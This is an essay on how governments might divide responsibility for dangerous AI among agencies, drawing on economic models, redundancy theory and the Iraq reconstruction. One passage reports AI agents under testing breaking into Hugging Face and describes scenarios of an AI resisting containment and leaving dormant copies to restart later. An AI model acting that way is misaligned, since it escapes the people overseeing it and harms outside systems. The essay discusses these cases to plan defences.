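# Dividing responsibility for dangerous AI capabilities among separate institutions

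## What can be divided, and how

Governing a dangerous technology takes several kinds of public work, and a state can give them all to one institution or divide them among several. Nuclear power, banking, epidemic disease and computer security each have their own division of labour, and governments have often changed it after something went wrong. For artificial intelligence (AI), most of these choices are still open. In practice, they are about who stops an AI system that has done serious damage, who finds out what caused the damage, who repairs it, and who decides when development may resume. A single agency could do all of this, or half a dozen national and international agencies could share the work with the company that built the system.

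An institution's mandate consists of the tasks that a law or other formal decision gives it and its powers to carry them out. Dividing responsibility means writing several mandates where one might have been enough.

### The functions

Six functions matter here, and they call for rather different organisations.

- Promoting the technology covers research funding, investment and the use of AI in public services. It takes money and good relations with industry, needs few coercive powers and little secrecy, and can proceed over years.
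- Assessing capabilities means finding out what a system can do, preferably before anyone outside the company uses it. The assessor needs skilled engineers and must keep secrets, because the models that matter most may not be public: Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers' internal models to be, more often than not, more capable than the ones they sell.
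- Making and enforcing rules is the work of a regulator, which supervises developers or operators and penalises breaches. It needs lawyers, inspectors and legal powers, and it has to work largely in the open, since companies cannot follow rules they have not seen. It is also slow. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, observe that traditional rulemaking often moves more slowly than the technology it is meant to govern.
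- Emergency response falls to a response body, which has to contain the damage within hours or minutes. It needs staff on call and strong powers for a limited time, such as the power to cut a system off from the network, and it may have to keep its methods secret while the emergency lasts.
- Investigation establishes what happened and why, and an investigation body neither regulates nor prosecutes. It can take months. What it cannot do without is access: in remarks that Common Dreams quoted, Arnold and Llerena describe crash investigators who arrive with legal authority to compel evidence and preserve records, and who then tell the public what they found. Witnesses may need confidentiality first, and the public needs the findings afterwards.
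- Recovery means restoring services, compensating people and rebuilding. A recovery body needs money, local knowledge and patience more than it needs emergency powers. British guidance, the *National Recovery Guidance* (2007), put the usual length of recovery at years rather than months.

Published lists of functions for AI governance differ mostly in how much they cover what happens after an accident. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks for international bodies, including safety research, standard-setting, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. It notes that these tasks could be divided among organisations in more than one way. The eight do not include emergency response or recovery. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new international bodies, includes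 "stabilization and emergency response" as one of its seven categories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers more of the aftermath in its criteria for judging a state's capacity: an emergency plan that includes AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises held since 2024, reviews after incidents, and records of system recovery or of checks that the corrective action worked.

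None of these lists includes permission to resume as a separate function. That decision draws on several of the listed functions: the investigators' account of the cause, the assessors' view of whether the repaired system is safe, and the regulator's power to refuse. If these belong to three institutions, someone has to make the final decision, and a government can easily write all three mandates without settling who that is.

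### Ways of splitting the work

The most familiar division is by function, with different bodies doing different jobs at the same time. When a building collapses in England, the fire service searches for people under the rubble, ambulance crews treat the injured and the police guard what may be a crime scene. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Guidance on development of a site clearance capability in England and Wales* (2012, replaced by the government in 2016) sets out this division. These jobs can conflict because everyone is on the same site. The fire service wants to move debris to reach survivors, and the police may want it left where it fell.

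A government can also divide the work by phase. In Britain, the police usually chair the group that directs the response to a major emergency, and the local authority takes over as chair for the recovery. *Recovery*, a UK government booklet for local authorities, says this handover may happen within hours, days or weeks. It also says that one organisation seldom suits both phases because fire and ambulance services are very busy for a short time, the police stay longer, and the recovery can stretch a council "to extraordinary levels".

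Division by hazard or sector gives each kind of danger its own institution. Under its 2012 scheme, the Department for Communities and Local Government normally led central government's part in clearing a collapsed site, but the environment department would normally lead if the site was a civil nuclear facility. Britain has taken a similar approach to AI. Prabhakar and colleagues note that it relies on existing sectoral regulators. The arrangement works well when an event fits a single category, but an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is at once an AI failure, a cyber attack, a health emergency and possibly a crime.

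The last way to divide responsibility is by level, from local to international. In the United States, a local government that cannot cope with a disaster asks its state for help, and a state that cannot cope asks the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Government Technology, a trade magazine, calls this sequence "sometimes cumbersome". The European Union divides enforcement of its AI Act between its own institutions and those of the member states. At the international level, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would be governed by a "regime complex" of several institutions within and across several functional areas, rather than by one world body.

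Most real arrangements use more than one of these divisions. The British scheme for collapsed buildings uses all of them, which may be why it includes an annex setting out who does what.

### Holding the parts together

Once a government has divided the work, it needs a way to coordinate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities*, written in 2011 for the United States Congress, distinguishes six kinds of collaboration between agencies. No law defines these six kinds, according to the report, and three of them matter most here.

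In a merger, the government permanently transfers all or part of several agencies, with their staff, money and legal authority, to one organisation. In the classic American example, the National Security Act of 1947 put the departments of the Army, the Navy and the new Air Force under what became the Department of Defense. A merged agency has one head, who can settle disputes by giving an order. But the disputes still arise within the agency, where outsiders are less likely to see them.

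The Congressional Research Service uses "coordination" to mean an arrangement in which agencies stay separate but one of them, the lead agency, has formal authority to direct the others in a particular task. The Secret Service has this role at events such as presidential nominating conventions. The other agencies may still not comply, and the lead agency may lack the money or legal power to make them.

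A coordinating council has no such authority. Its members are roughly equal, and they advise, exchange information and make promises to one another. In England and Wales, for example, the local resilience forum in each police area brings together emergency services, councils and health bodies to prepare plans and run exercises, but it has no resources and no operational duties in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service warns that, with nobody in charge of such bodies, some members may take part half-heartedly or not at all, even to the point of endangering the joint effort.

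These arrangements differ in who must answer for a failure. Under guidance from New Zealand's Public Service Commission on voluntary coordination, each department's chief executive answers to their own minister for that department's contribution. One chief executive and one minister answer for the quality of the advice on the shared work only when there is a lead agency. Under a council, then, the joint work can fail even though every member did its own part correctly, and no one has to answer for that failure.

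These categories blur in practice. One member of a council may know so much more than the rest that it sets the agenda, and a nominal lead may do little more than approve what the others have agreed. A president's backing can matter more than a statute. The White House Office of Homeland Security, set up after the attacks of September 2001, could review agencies' budgets but not veto them, had no funds to distribute, and expected a staff of only about 100. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Coordinative Mechanisms* (2002) judged its influence substantial, partly because its first director was close to the president. The study also lists the standard complaints that coordinators add a layer of bureaucracy, outlive the priority that produced them, and are either too weak to coordinate anyone or strong enough to interfere with agencies' work.

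Emergency services have partly solved this problem. In the 1970s Californian firefighters developed the Incident Command System, in which many organisations contribute people and equipment but work within a single hierarchy until the incident ends. The IBM Center for The Business of Government describes it as a blend of hierarchy and network. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security asked emergency responders at every level of American government to adopt it. Such an arrangement depends on preparation. The National Institute of Justice's *Coordination Model* warns that agencies that have not built working relationships before an emergency may end up competing with each other during it.

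### Trigger and handover

If different institutions act at different times, triggers and handovers also need settling. A trigger is the condition that starts or ends an institution's emergency role. A handover is the transfer of authority, information and, where necessary, staff from one institution to the next.

A house fire shows both on a small scale. The emergency call is the trigger for bringing in the fire service, and the incident commander is in charge while the house burns. The trigger for leaving is a "safe state", in which hazards may remain but somebody has measures in place to manage them, according to the British fire chiefs' guidance, NFCC's *Make an effective handover to the responsible person*. The commander tells the owner what the hazards are and records the time, the owner's details, the remaining hazards, the decisions taken during the incident, and the owner's formal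 acceptance of responsibility. From then on, the householder is responsible for looking after the property, according to Oxfordshire County Council's *After a fire*.

The owner is only one of the recipients. If the structure looks unsafe, the emergency services notify the local building control officer, according to Humberside Fire and Rescue Service's *What to do after a fire*. The insurer needs to know the cause and extent of the damage before it pays. In the City of Fremont, California, a building inspector, not the fire service, decides whether a damaged building is fit to occupy.

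Each recipient has its own purpose and timetable, and nobody is required to reconcile them. Moneywise's *After a Florida woman's house fire* describes a Tampa homeowner whom the city gave 21 days to demolish her burnt house, while her insurer needed about 60 days to investigate. Demolition would have destroyed the evidence for her claim. The city was protecting the public and the insurer was checking a claim, as their mandates allowed, but she was left to deal with the conflict between their timetables. The insurer eventually finished its investigation and declared the house a total loss.

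A rule can close part of such a gap by requiring separate institutions to communicate and by setting aside money for the next step. In Duluth, Minnesota, an insurer whose final settlement exceeds 49 percent of the value of the policy must notify the building official, who requires a quarter of the settlement to go into an account held by the city. If the owner never repairs the building, the city can use that money to demolish it.

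Larger emergencies need a more elaborate version of the commander's record. The UK government's *Guidance on testing the handover from Response to Recovery* suggests that the police pass control to the local authority once the emergency is contained with "no significant risk of resurgence", public safety measures are working, and the recovery group is set up with the local authority able to chair it. The chairs of the response and recovery groups should agree the criteria and sign a handover certificate. Under College of Policing guidance, the responders set the criteria during the response, and the chair of the future recovery group takes part. The recovery group's readiness is easy to overlook, but without it a response body can finish its work on time and have nobody to hand over to.

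### What a split gains and what it costs

The main argument for dividing responsibility is that it avoids giving one institution conflicting aims. An agency that must both make its country a leader in AI and police AI developers has a reason to be lenient with them, which can affect the judgement of even honest officials. A regulator that investigates an accident it failed to prevent has a similar conflict. Separation gives each aim its own advocate. It also allows specialisation, since the people who can shut down a computer network at short notice are unlikely to be the best people to run a compensation scheme for five years.

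Dividing responsibility can also create gaps, overlaps and delay. Agencies with neighbouring mandates may be unsure who is responsible for what, compete with one another or, as the Congressional Research Service warns, work at cross-purposes. Deliberately giving two institutions the same task, so that one can catch what the other misses, is a sensible precaution when a single missed warning could be disastrous. But both need to know that they have the task. When the overlap is accidental, each tends to assume that the other is dealing with the problem, which makes a missed warning more likely. Delay is harder to avoid, because each additional body with a right to be consulted adds time.

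Scholars have also tried to work out how these considerations balance using formal models, but the AI literature has not settled the question. LawAI's review leaves open whether governing advanced AI might need a combined institution with a dual mandate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

### Why AI makes the trade-off sharper

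The developer of an advanced AI system usually knows far more than any government agency about how the system works. Arnold and Llerena call this a major knowledge gap between companies and governments. In most other emergencies, such as fires, the state brings the expertise. The developer also controls the computers on which the system runs, at least until a copy gets out. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face shut the intrusion down on its own. It then rebuilt the affected systems, and didn't know whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward. The first responder and the only organisation able to identify the culprit were both private companies. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* pointed out that what officials learned afterwards depended on voluntary disclosure.

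A government that divides responsibility neatly among its own agencies may still leave out the most important participant, the company that develops the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for clear handoffs between model developers, the platforms that host models and the businesses that deploy them, which would add to the handoffs between public agencies. It also calls for defined authority to take disruptive steps such as disabling an application or pausing a model's further training. Deciding when to resume is more awkward, because the company may have commercial reasons to restart soon. OpenAI has such reasons, and it is the company that Arnold and Llerena ask how and when it intended to restart testing after the July breach.

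Speed is the other difference. The agents in July carried out tens of thousands of automated actions before anyone noticed, according to Lawfare. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers much graver cases, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. He warns that some could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidental cases he proposes circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. Agencies debate the trigger in advance, so nobody has to convene a meeting while the damage spreads. Gruetzemacher thinks fixed cut-offs are not enough against a system that is deliberately resisting, and he wants escalating measures that somebody must authorise, up to shutting down power supplies. It then matters a great deal whether one agency is in charge or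 the agencies can only consult each other through a council.

The end of such an emergency may be harder to recognise than its beginning. In Gruetzemacher's account, an AI system that responders have contained could have left dormant copies on other devices, ready to start again when the restrictions lift. A response body may therefore need the developer's help to make the technical judgement that there is "no significant risk of resurgence". If a recovery body begins restoring networks too early, it could undo the containment.

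## What theory and comparative studies predict

Economists and political scientists have modelled most of these trade-offs, usually in settings other than AI, such as teachers' pay, aircraft and guards at nuclear plants. Their results conflict. Models of incentives generally support separating competing aims, while models of reliability support giving an important task to more than one body. Neither kind covers in much detail what happens when the bodies have to pass work to one another.

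### When only one of two aims is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to test results. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Attention is limited, so rewarding the measured task draws attention away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when one task can be measured well.

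An agency that both promotes a technology and regulates its safety has a similar problem. A minister can announce the investment and jobs that promotion brings, but successful safety work mostly prevents accidents, which is harder to show.

Suppose such an agency puts effort e1 into promotion and e2 into safety. The government rewards it with b for each unit of promotion. It offers nothing for safety, but the staff care about safety anyway and value each unit at 1. Effort costs the agency

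(e1² + e2²)/2 + 0.5·e1·e2.

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort dearer than the one before. The last term makes either task dearer the more the agency does of the other. The agency chooses the efforts that give it the largest value of b·e1 + e2 after subtracting this cost. At that point one more unit of each task costs exactly what it brings in:

e1 + 0.5·e2 = b
e2 + 0.5·e1 = 1

For b between 0.5 and 2, the solution is e1 = (4b − 2)/3 and e2 = (4 − 2b)/3.

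| Reward for promotion (b) | Promotion effort | Safety effort, combined agency | Safety effort, separate agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The staff care as much about safety in the bottom row as in the top one, and nobody has bribed them or told them to go easy on companies. A separate safety agency with the same motive and no second task keeps e2 at 1, because it weighs a benefit of e2 against a cost of e2²/2, and the reward for promotion does not affect its choice.

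The example makes separation look better than it should, mainly because it ignores the effort two agencies would spend exchanging information and settling disputes. If coordination took up a third of the separate agency's effort, safety effort would fall to 0.67. That is no more than the combined agency's when b is 1, but still twice the combined agency's when b is 1.5, so the case for separation depends on how lopsided the rewards are. The example also assumes that the new safety agency has enough money and expertise to do its job, and that its staff have no other reward for promotion work, such as a future job in the industry.

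The result also depends heavily on the last term of the cost formula, which is positive because the tasks compete for attention. But some tasks help each other. An engineer who has tested a model may find it easier to write sensible rules for models of that kind. If the term were −0.5 instead of 0.5, a combined agency with b at 1 would put 2 units of effort into each task, compared with 1 unit each from two separate agencies. Raising b to 1.5 would then increase safety effort to 2.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teachers: rewarding basic skills does less harm, and may do good, when teaching them makes the other skills easier to teach. In their model, doing one task has to make the other easier for the people who do the work; a public benefit from having both done is not enough.

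Reducing b is another remedy, and it is cheaper than creating a new agency. Cutting b from 1.5 to 1 doubles the combined agency's safety effort but halves promotion. Companies do something similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food chains typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. In their interpretation, a bonus would have tempted the managers to neglect the long-term value of restaurants they did not own.

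Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled an employer dividing many small tasks between two workers. They found that each task should have only one person responsible for it, and that one worker should get the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, while the other gets the rest, with weaker ones. Dividing tasks this way would not necessarily separate promotion from safety. A safety agency that the government judges by the number of inspections it completes could neglect the harder question of whether a design is sound. Holmstrom and Milgrom call their analysis of how to divide tasks a first pass and admit that it "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", since an employer cannot always separate tasks.

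### Advocates and capture

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that separating opposing aims also improves the search for evidence. A government might ask one official to investigate the case for and against a new technology, and be able to reward the official only according to what it eventually decides. If the official finds strong evidence in favour and then equally strong evidence against, the two cancel out and the government leaves things as they are, as it would if the official had found nothing. The official would lose the reward for the first discovery by making the second, and so has little reason to look for it. Two advocates with opposite causes do not have this problem, because each gains from finding evidence for its own side.

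A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they argue against each other. This holds even when contracts can reward the information provided as well as the decision.

Courts work on roughly this principle, but they have a judge to decide between the two sides. Two advocate agencies with nobody above them could each make a strong case without any decision being reached. An advocate also has a reason to hide evidence that hurts its cause, which is tolerable if its opponent can find the same evidence independently. This may be difficult with advanced AI, since both agencies would have to ask the developer for access.

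Separation may also protect against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort considered a company that knows more about its own costs than the government does. A regulator can discover part of the truth, and the company can offer it favours to hide what it finds. A single regulator can hide everything that supervision uncovers. If the government divides supervision between two regulators, each learns only a part and does not know what the other has found. Each can therefore hide less for the company, and the government can spend less on keeping both honest.

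This protection comes from keeping the regulators partly ignorant of each other's findings, which can be a problem for safety. A minor fault known to one regulator may be dangerous only in combination with a fault known to the other. Somebody above them has to read both reports together.

### Giving two bodies the same task

The classic defence of overlap between agencies is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), in which the political scientist Martin Landau argues against the belief that a well-run government has no duplication. He begins with a flight on which the rudder was faulty and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough spare ones (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become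 highly reliable?*, 2022). He also thought an organisation stripped to the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

If two bodies each miss 10% of dangers, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of dangers (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Adding a third such body would reduce this to 0.1%.

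These figures assume that the bodies' misses are independent. Suppose instead that a fifth of each body's misses have a common cause, perhaps because both rely on test results from the same developer. Both bodies then miss 2% of dangers for that shared reason. Each misses another 8% for its own reasons, and these misses overlap in about 0.64% of cases. Together the two bodies miss about 2.6% of dangers, well over twice the original figure. A third body hardly helps, because the total cannot fall below 2%. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states that no amount of redundancy can reduce the probability of failure below that of the common cause. A government may therefore catch more dangers by giving the second body different sources of information than by creating a third.

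Redundancy also increases false alarms when either body can raise the alarm alone. If each body wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems, together they flag 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), assuming again that their errors are independent. Suppose ten of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. One body catches nine of them and raises about 50 false alarms, while two bodies catch an average of 9.9 and raise about 97 false alarms. If the government acts only when both bodies agree, false alarms drop to two or three, but the pair misses 19% of the dangerous systems, nearly twice as many as one body working alone. The effect of adding a second assessor therefore depends on whether one alarm is enough to trigger action. One alarm might be enough for a short pause that does little harm if it proves unnecessary, but not for withdrawing a system permanently.

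Holmstrom and Milgrom's rule that each task should have one responsible person, which seems to contradict all this, comes from a model that treats two workers' efforts as interchangeable. In that model, a second person's look at a problem is worth no more than another hour from the first, so the model excludes the benefit Landau had in mind. The assumption is reasonable for routine work but much less so for spotting unfamiliar dangers.

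### When the second body makes things worse

Institutions, unlike spare engines, react to one another. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a political leader deciding how many agencies should handle a task when the agencies have their own preferences and choose how hard to work. Redundancy can help a leader whose agencies want something different. It helps less if even one agency has aims similar to the leader's. In that case each agency may leave the work to the others, and several can achieve less than one would. Ting also found that a leader who can take the task away from an agency may not need a second one.

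Slacking can cancel the gain from adding a second body. If each body relaxes because the other exists, and misses 32% of dangers instead of 10%, the two together miss about 10%, and the public pays for two bodies to get the protection it had from one. Overseers can free-ride too. In Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, several legislators supervise the same agency, and whatever one discovers becomes known to the others. Each is tempted to let another pay for the audit, so the agency may receive less scrutiny than they would jointly want.

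After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra security forces could increase the risk they were supposed to reduce. He identified three ways this might happen: a common error that defeats all the guards, guards who shirk because others are on duty, and overcompensation, when people take more risks because they feel protected. Adding guards also adds people who might help an attacker. If each guard has a 1% chance of being willing to do so, the chance that at least one of ten would is nearly 10%. Similarly, each institution that receives secrets about dangerous AI models is another place from which somebody could steal them.

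The evidence for Sagan's argument is mostly theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Common errors could make the system backfire and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not cause it to backfire. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards influence one another's performance and thought the problem extended to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

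Much overlap between government programmes was never intended as a precaution. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran (2011) attributes duplicate American programmes to the committee system of Congress, where each committee protects its territory by creating and keeping its own programmes. More than a dozen federal agencies, for example, shared responsibility for food safety. Doran allows that overlap can make a policy more reliable when the programmes fail independently, but nobody had designed these programmes to do so. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between government and business in China and found that bureaucratic redundancy was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors.

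Overlapping bodies may also compete for the same scarce experts. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks complained in the *911 Report* that duplication in American counter-terrorism placed extra demands on already stretched collectors of technical intelligence, such as the National Security Agency. Engineers who can test advanced AI models are also scarce. Three assessment bodies could easily end up recruiting from one another or hiring the same contractor, which would bring back the common cause of failure they were meant to avoid.

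### Chains of handovers

Redundant bodies work in parallel, so only one has to succeed. But when an emergency passes from detection to containment, investigation and recovery, every handover has to succeed. If there are four handovers and each succeeds 95% of the time, all four succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Nearly one emergency in five goes wrong somewhere, even though each institution can truthfully report a 95% success rate. In a more extreme example from Acquisition Talk, a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

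For the whole chain of four to succeed 95% of the time again, each handover would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time. The simplest way to improve the odds is to have fewer handovers. Another is to give each handover a second, independent route, such as a liaison officer who moves with the case, in addition to the written record. A handover then fails only when both routes fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds about 99% of the time. Staff who transfer from the response body to the recovery body could serve as such a route, provided they know things the written record leaves out.

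The calculation assumes that each handover either works or fails. Many real failures are partial or late, and a capable recipient can often repair them by asking questions. But a bad first handover can make later ones harder, since an investigator who receives no preserved records has little to pass on to the regulator. The 81% figure is best read as an illustration of the risk in long chains, not as an estimate for any actual government.

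### Regulators with several purposes

Formal models can show that a conflicting mandate might damage safety, but not how often it does. Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) is one of the few attempts to find out by comparing many agencies. It uses grades from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office under President George W. Bush scored federal programmes on their purpose, planning, management and results. Regulators that also had other work did worse on average than agencies that only regulated and agencies that did not regulate at all.

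This is consistent with the multitask model but does not prove it. The grades reflect the judgement of budget officials, who looked at management and stated goals more than at accidents. Congress also did not assign mandates at random. It may have given several purposes to the agencies with the hardest problems, and those agencies might have scored badly under any structure.

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, an agency of the United States Department of the Interior. From 1982 it leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, supervised the safety of their drilling and collected the government's royalties. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Critics quickly blamed the agency's structure, because it collected billions of dollars a year from the industry it policed. A scandal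 over employees who accepted gifts from oil companies had already damaged its reputation. In May the Secretary of the Interior, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

Carrigan doubts that the conflict between revenue and safety explains what went wrong, because the agency had already kept the two largely apart, with separate staff in different parts of the country. He puts more weight on politics. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties had wanted more oil from the Gulf while they closed most other American waters to drilling, and the agency did broadly what they asked. In terms of the example above, elected politicians had set b high. Dividing the agency does not by itself change what they want, and a separate safety body still depends on them for its budget.

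He also thinks that governments often have good reasons for combining functions. Decisions about where to lease, how to drill and what to inspect depend on much of the same information, and separate agencies have to find new ways to share what colleagues once shared informally. On this view, breaking up a regulator makes most sense when its tasks conflict seriously and need little coordination. When they conflict but also need close coordination, a break-up reduces the conflict but makes coordination harder. The agency may still be to blame for poor oversight, but Carrigan's argument makes its combined structure a less convincing explanation and gives a reason to be suspicious of reforms that governments announce within weeks of a disaster.

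### Tools for agencies that share a field

If separation and merger both have drawbacks, a government can leave the agencies as they are and improve coordination between them. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), a study of American law by Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, describes four main tools for doing this.

- Consultation requires or allows one agency to seek another's advice before it acts. It has more force when the law also obliges the agency to explain publicly why it rejected the advice.
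- Interagency agreements, usually called memoranda of understanding, set out who does what. They are cheap and very common, but courts generally will not enforce them, and agencies can let them fall out of use.
- Joint policymaking commits agencies to writing rules together. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation issued joint standards for the greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy of cars, which spared manufacturers two conflicting sets of rules.
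- Presidential management uses executive orders, the White House budget office or a designated adviser to bring agencies into line.

Freeman and Rossi generally prefer such tools to wholesale mergers, because overlapping agencies can bring different expertise to a problem. They accept that coordination takes staff and time. Their examples mostly concern rulemaking, where agencies can negotiate for months. Consultation that improves a rule on car emissions could be disastrous if a response body had to complete it before cutting off an AI system that was copying itself. Agencies would have to consult in advance for emergencies.

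### Predictions for the cases

Theory predicts that conflicting aims will do the most damage when politicians strongly reward one aim and cannot easily see the other. Such an agency will tend to neglect the less visible aim even if its staff are honest. Separation should help only if the new safety body has its own money, expertise and political support. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, is an obvious test case. A combined agency that stayed strict under heavy pressure to promote would be evidence against the prediction. If a regulator was separated and stayed as lenient as before, that would suggest that structure matters less than politics.

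Dividing responsibility should work better when each institution learns what the others know early enough to use it. When information isn't passed on, the government is likely to act late, even if someone in it had the decisive fact. British bank supervision before 2007, which three authorities shared, is a fairly direct test of this prediction. Institutions that share information still need separate sources, because two bodies that depend on the same company's account are likely to make the same mistake.

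Handovers are likely to go wrong more often when the parties have not agreed on a trigger beforehand. The response body is then likely to start late, and to leave too soon or stay too long. If officials ignored a clear trigger, that would show that writing one down is not enough.

When institutions disagree, or when each could reasonably wait for another, the outcome is likely to depend on whether one named person or office has the authority to decide and knows it. If nobody knows they have that authority, the joint decision will probably come late or never. Clear authority should matter most in fast emergencies and in the decision to resume.

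## War and reconstruction in Iraq

Thomas Barnett, then a researcher at the United States Naval War College, made the best-known case for giving emergency response and recovery to separate organisations. Some proposals for AI emergencies use the same division. In *The Pentagon's New Map* (2004), he argued that the American military would inevitably split in two. A force he called Leviathan would win wars quickly, and a "system administrator" force, or SysAdmin, would do everything else, including peacekeeping, reconstruction, crisis response and fighting insurgents.

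The book came out in April 2004, a year into the American occupation of Iraq. The United States had nothing like SysAdmin there. It had put both the war and its aftermath under the Defense Department, and over the next decade it tried several times to build a civilian counterpart.

### Barnett's two forces

Barnett thought the two jobs suited different people. Leviathan's soldiers would be mostly young and aggressive, and SysAdmin's would be older and more experienced. Leviathan would use overwhelming force to end the violence fast. *Pentagon Vision Transforms War Agenda*, a hostile account of the plan, attributes to Barnett the statement that SysAdmin would "never come home". According to the same account, Leviathan would be outside the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, while SysAdmin would police the local population.

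Leviathan would be overwhelmingly American. SysAdmin would work best as a joint force from the "Functioning Core", Barnett's name for the countries that depend on one another economically. Governments that refused to join an invasion might still help rebuild. A multinational force would also have a better claim to police a foreign country for years than the army that just conquered it.

Supporters of the separate force worried about the army as much as about the country it occupied. A writer at the blog Chicago Boyz called the force probably Barnett's best idea, because soldiers may become worse at fighting if they spend their time on nation-building, for which they have neither training nor equipment. Barnett thought the division already existed in practice. *For real security, America must shrink the global gap*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes him as writing that America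 had "a Department of War and a Department of Everything Else". The reviewer expected the military to find the SysAdmin role the hardest part of the plan to accept.

Barnett only partly separated the two forces. He wanted to put the Marines in SysAdmin as a small Leviathan of its own, so the recovery force would also have been able to fight.

### Planning for the aftermath

Much of what the public knows about the planning for Iraq comes from the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), a temporary watchdog that Congress created to track reconstruction spending. SIGIR's *Hard Lessons* (2009) draws on hundreds of interviews, many with the senior officials involved. These officials were explaining their own part in a failure, and several blamed one another, but they largely agree on the sequence of events.

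In 2002 military planners at Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, were working on a four-phase plan in which Phase IV covered the aftermath of the war. From August the Joint Staff in Washington worried that the first three phases had swamped the planners. The two majors working on Phase IV had other duties that kept pulling them away. This is the kind of neglect that the multitask model predicts, and it supports the case for a separate recovery body.

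Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld wanted a single chain of command instead. He argued that it would make the move from combat to reconstruction seamless and prevent the division between soldiers and civilians that had occurred in Bosnia and Kosovo. Secretary of State Colin Powell agreed because he thought his own department was too small for the job. On 20 January 2003, President George W. Bush put the Defense Department in charge of postwar Iraq and created the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA) within it. The war began 56 days after ORHA moved into empty rooms at the Pentagon.

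Rumsfeld was now responsible for both the war and the reconstruction, but two organisations under him were competing to run the reconstruction. One was ORHA, led by the retired general Jay Garner. The other was a postwar task force under a brigadier general, which the Joint Staff had begun to set up in December. Garner asked to merge the two, and his superiors refused. He then proposed a single commander in Iraq, with one deputy in charge of the troops and another in charge of the civilian work. Rumsfeld eventually hung up on him. When Powell told Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that they had authorised two chains of command, they denied it, then checked and found he was right. Rumsfeld could have ended the rivalry with an order, but he didn't.

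ORHA had few resources of its own. It flew to Kuwait in March with 167 people and had $146 million in its account. Garner had told Rumsfeld that reconstruction would cost billions, and Rumsfeld replied that he was sadly mistaken if he expected the United States to spend even one billion. The army base in Kuwait had no room, so ORHA's staff moved into a Hilton hotel, where they could not connect to the military's secure network. They bought phone cards at the hotel gift shop. Central Command set many of their messages aside until 19 April, two days before ORHA reached Baghdad.

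The looting of the port of Umm Qasr was an early example of the consequences. On 27 March a disaster team from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) found the port in poor but working condition. Less than a week later, soldiers reported that more than 200 residents had carried off every useful piece of equipment, including a forklift. The soldiers said they had too few troops to stop the looting. A separate recovery body could not have stopped it either, unless it had arrived with its own troops or police, as Barnett's would have.

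Garner also asked the disaster team to survey damaged infrastructure elsewhere. The team refused because fighting continued and the work fell outside its normal mandate. Nobody had settled whether the team answered to USAID or ORHA, and Rumsfeld and Powell exchanged memos about this. The team agreed to do the survey work only after Garner threatened to throw it out.

### From one authority to several

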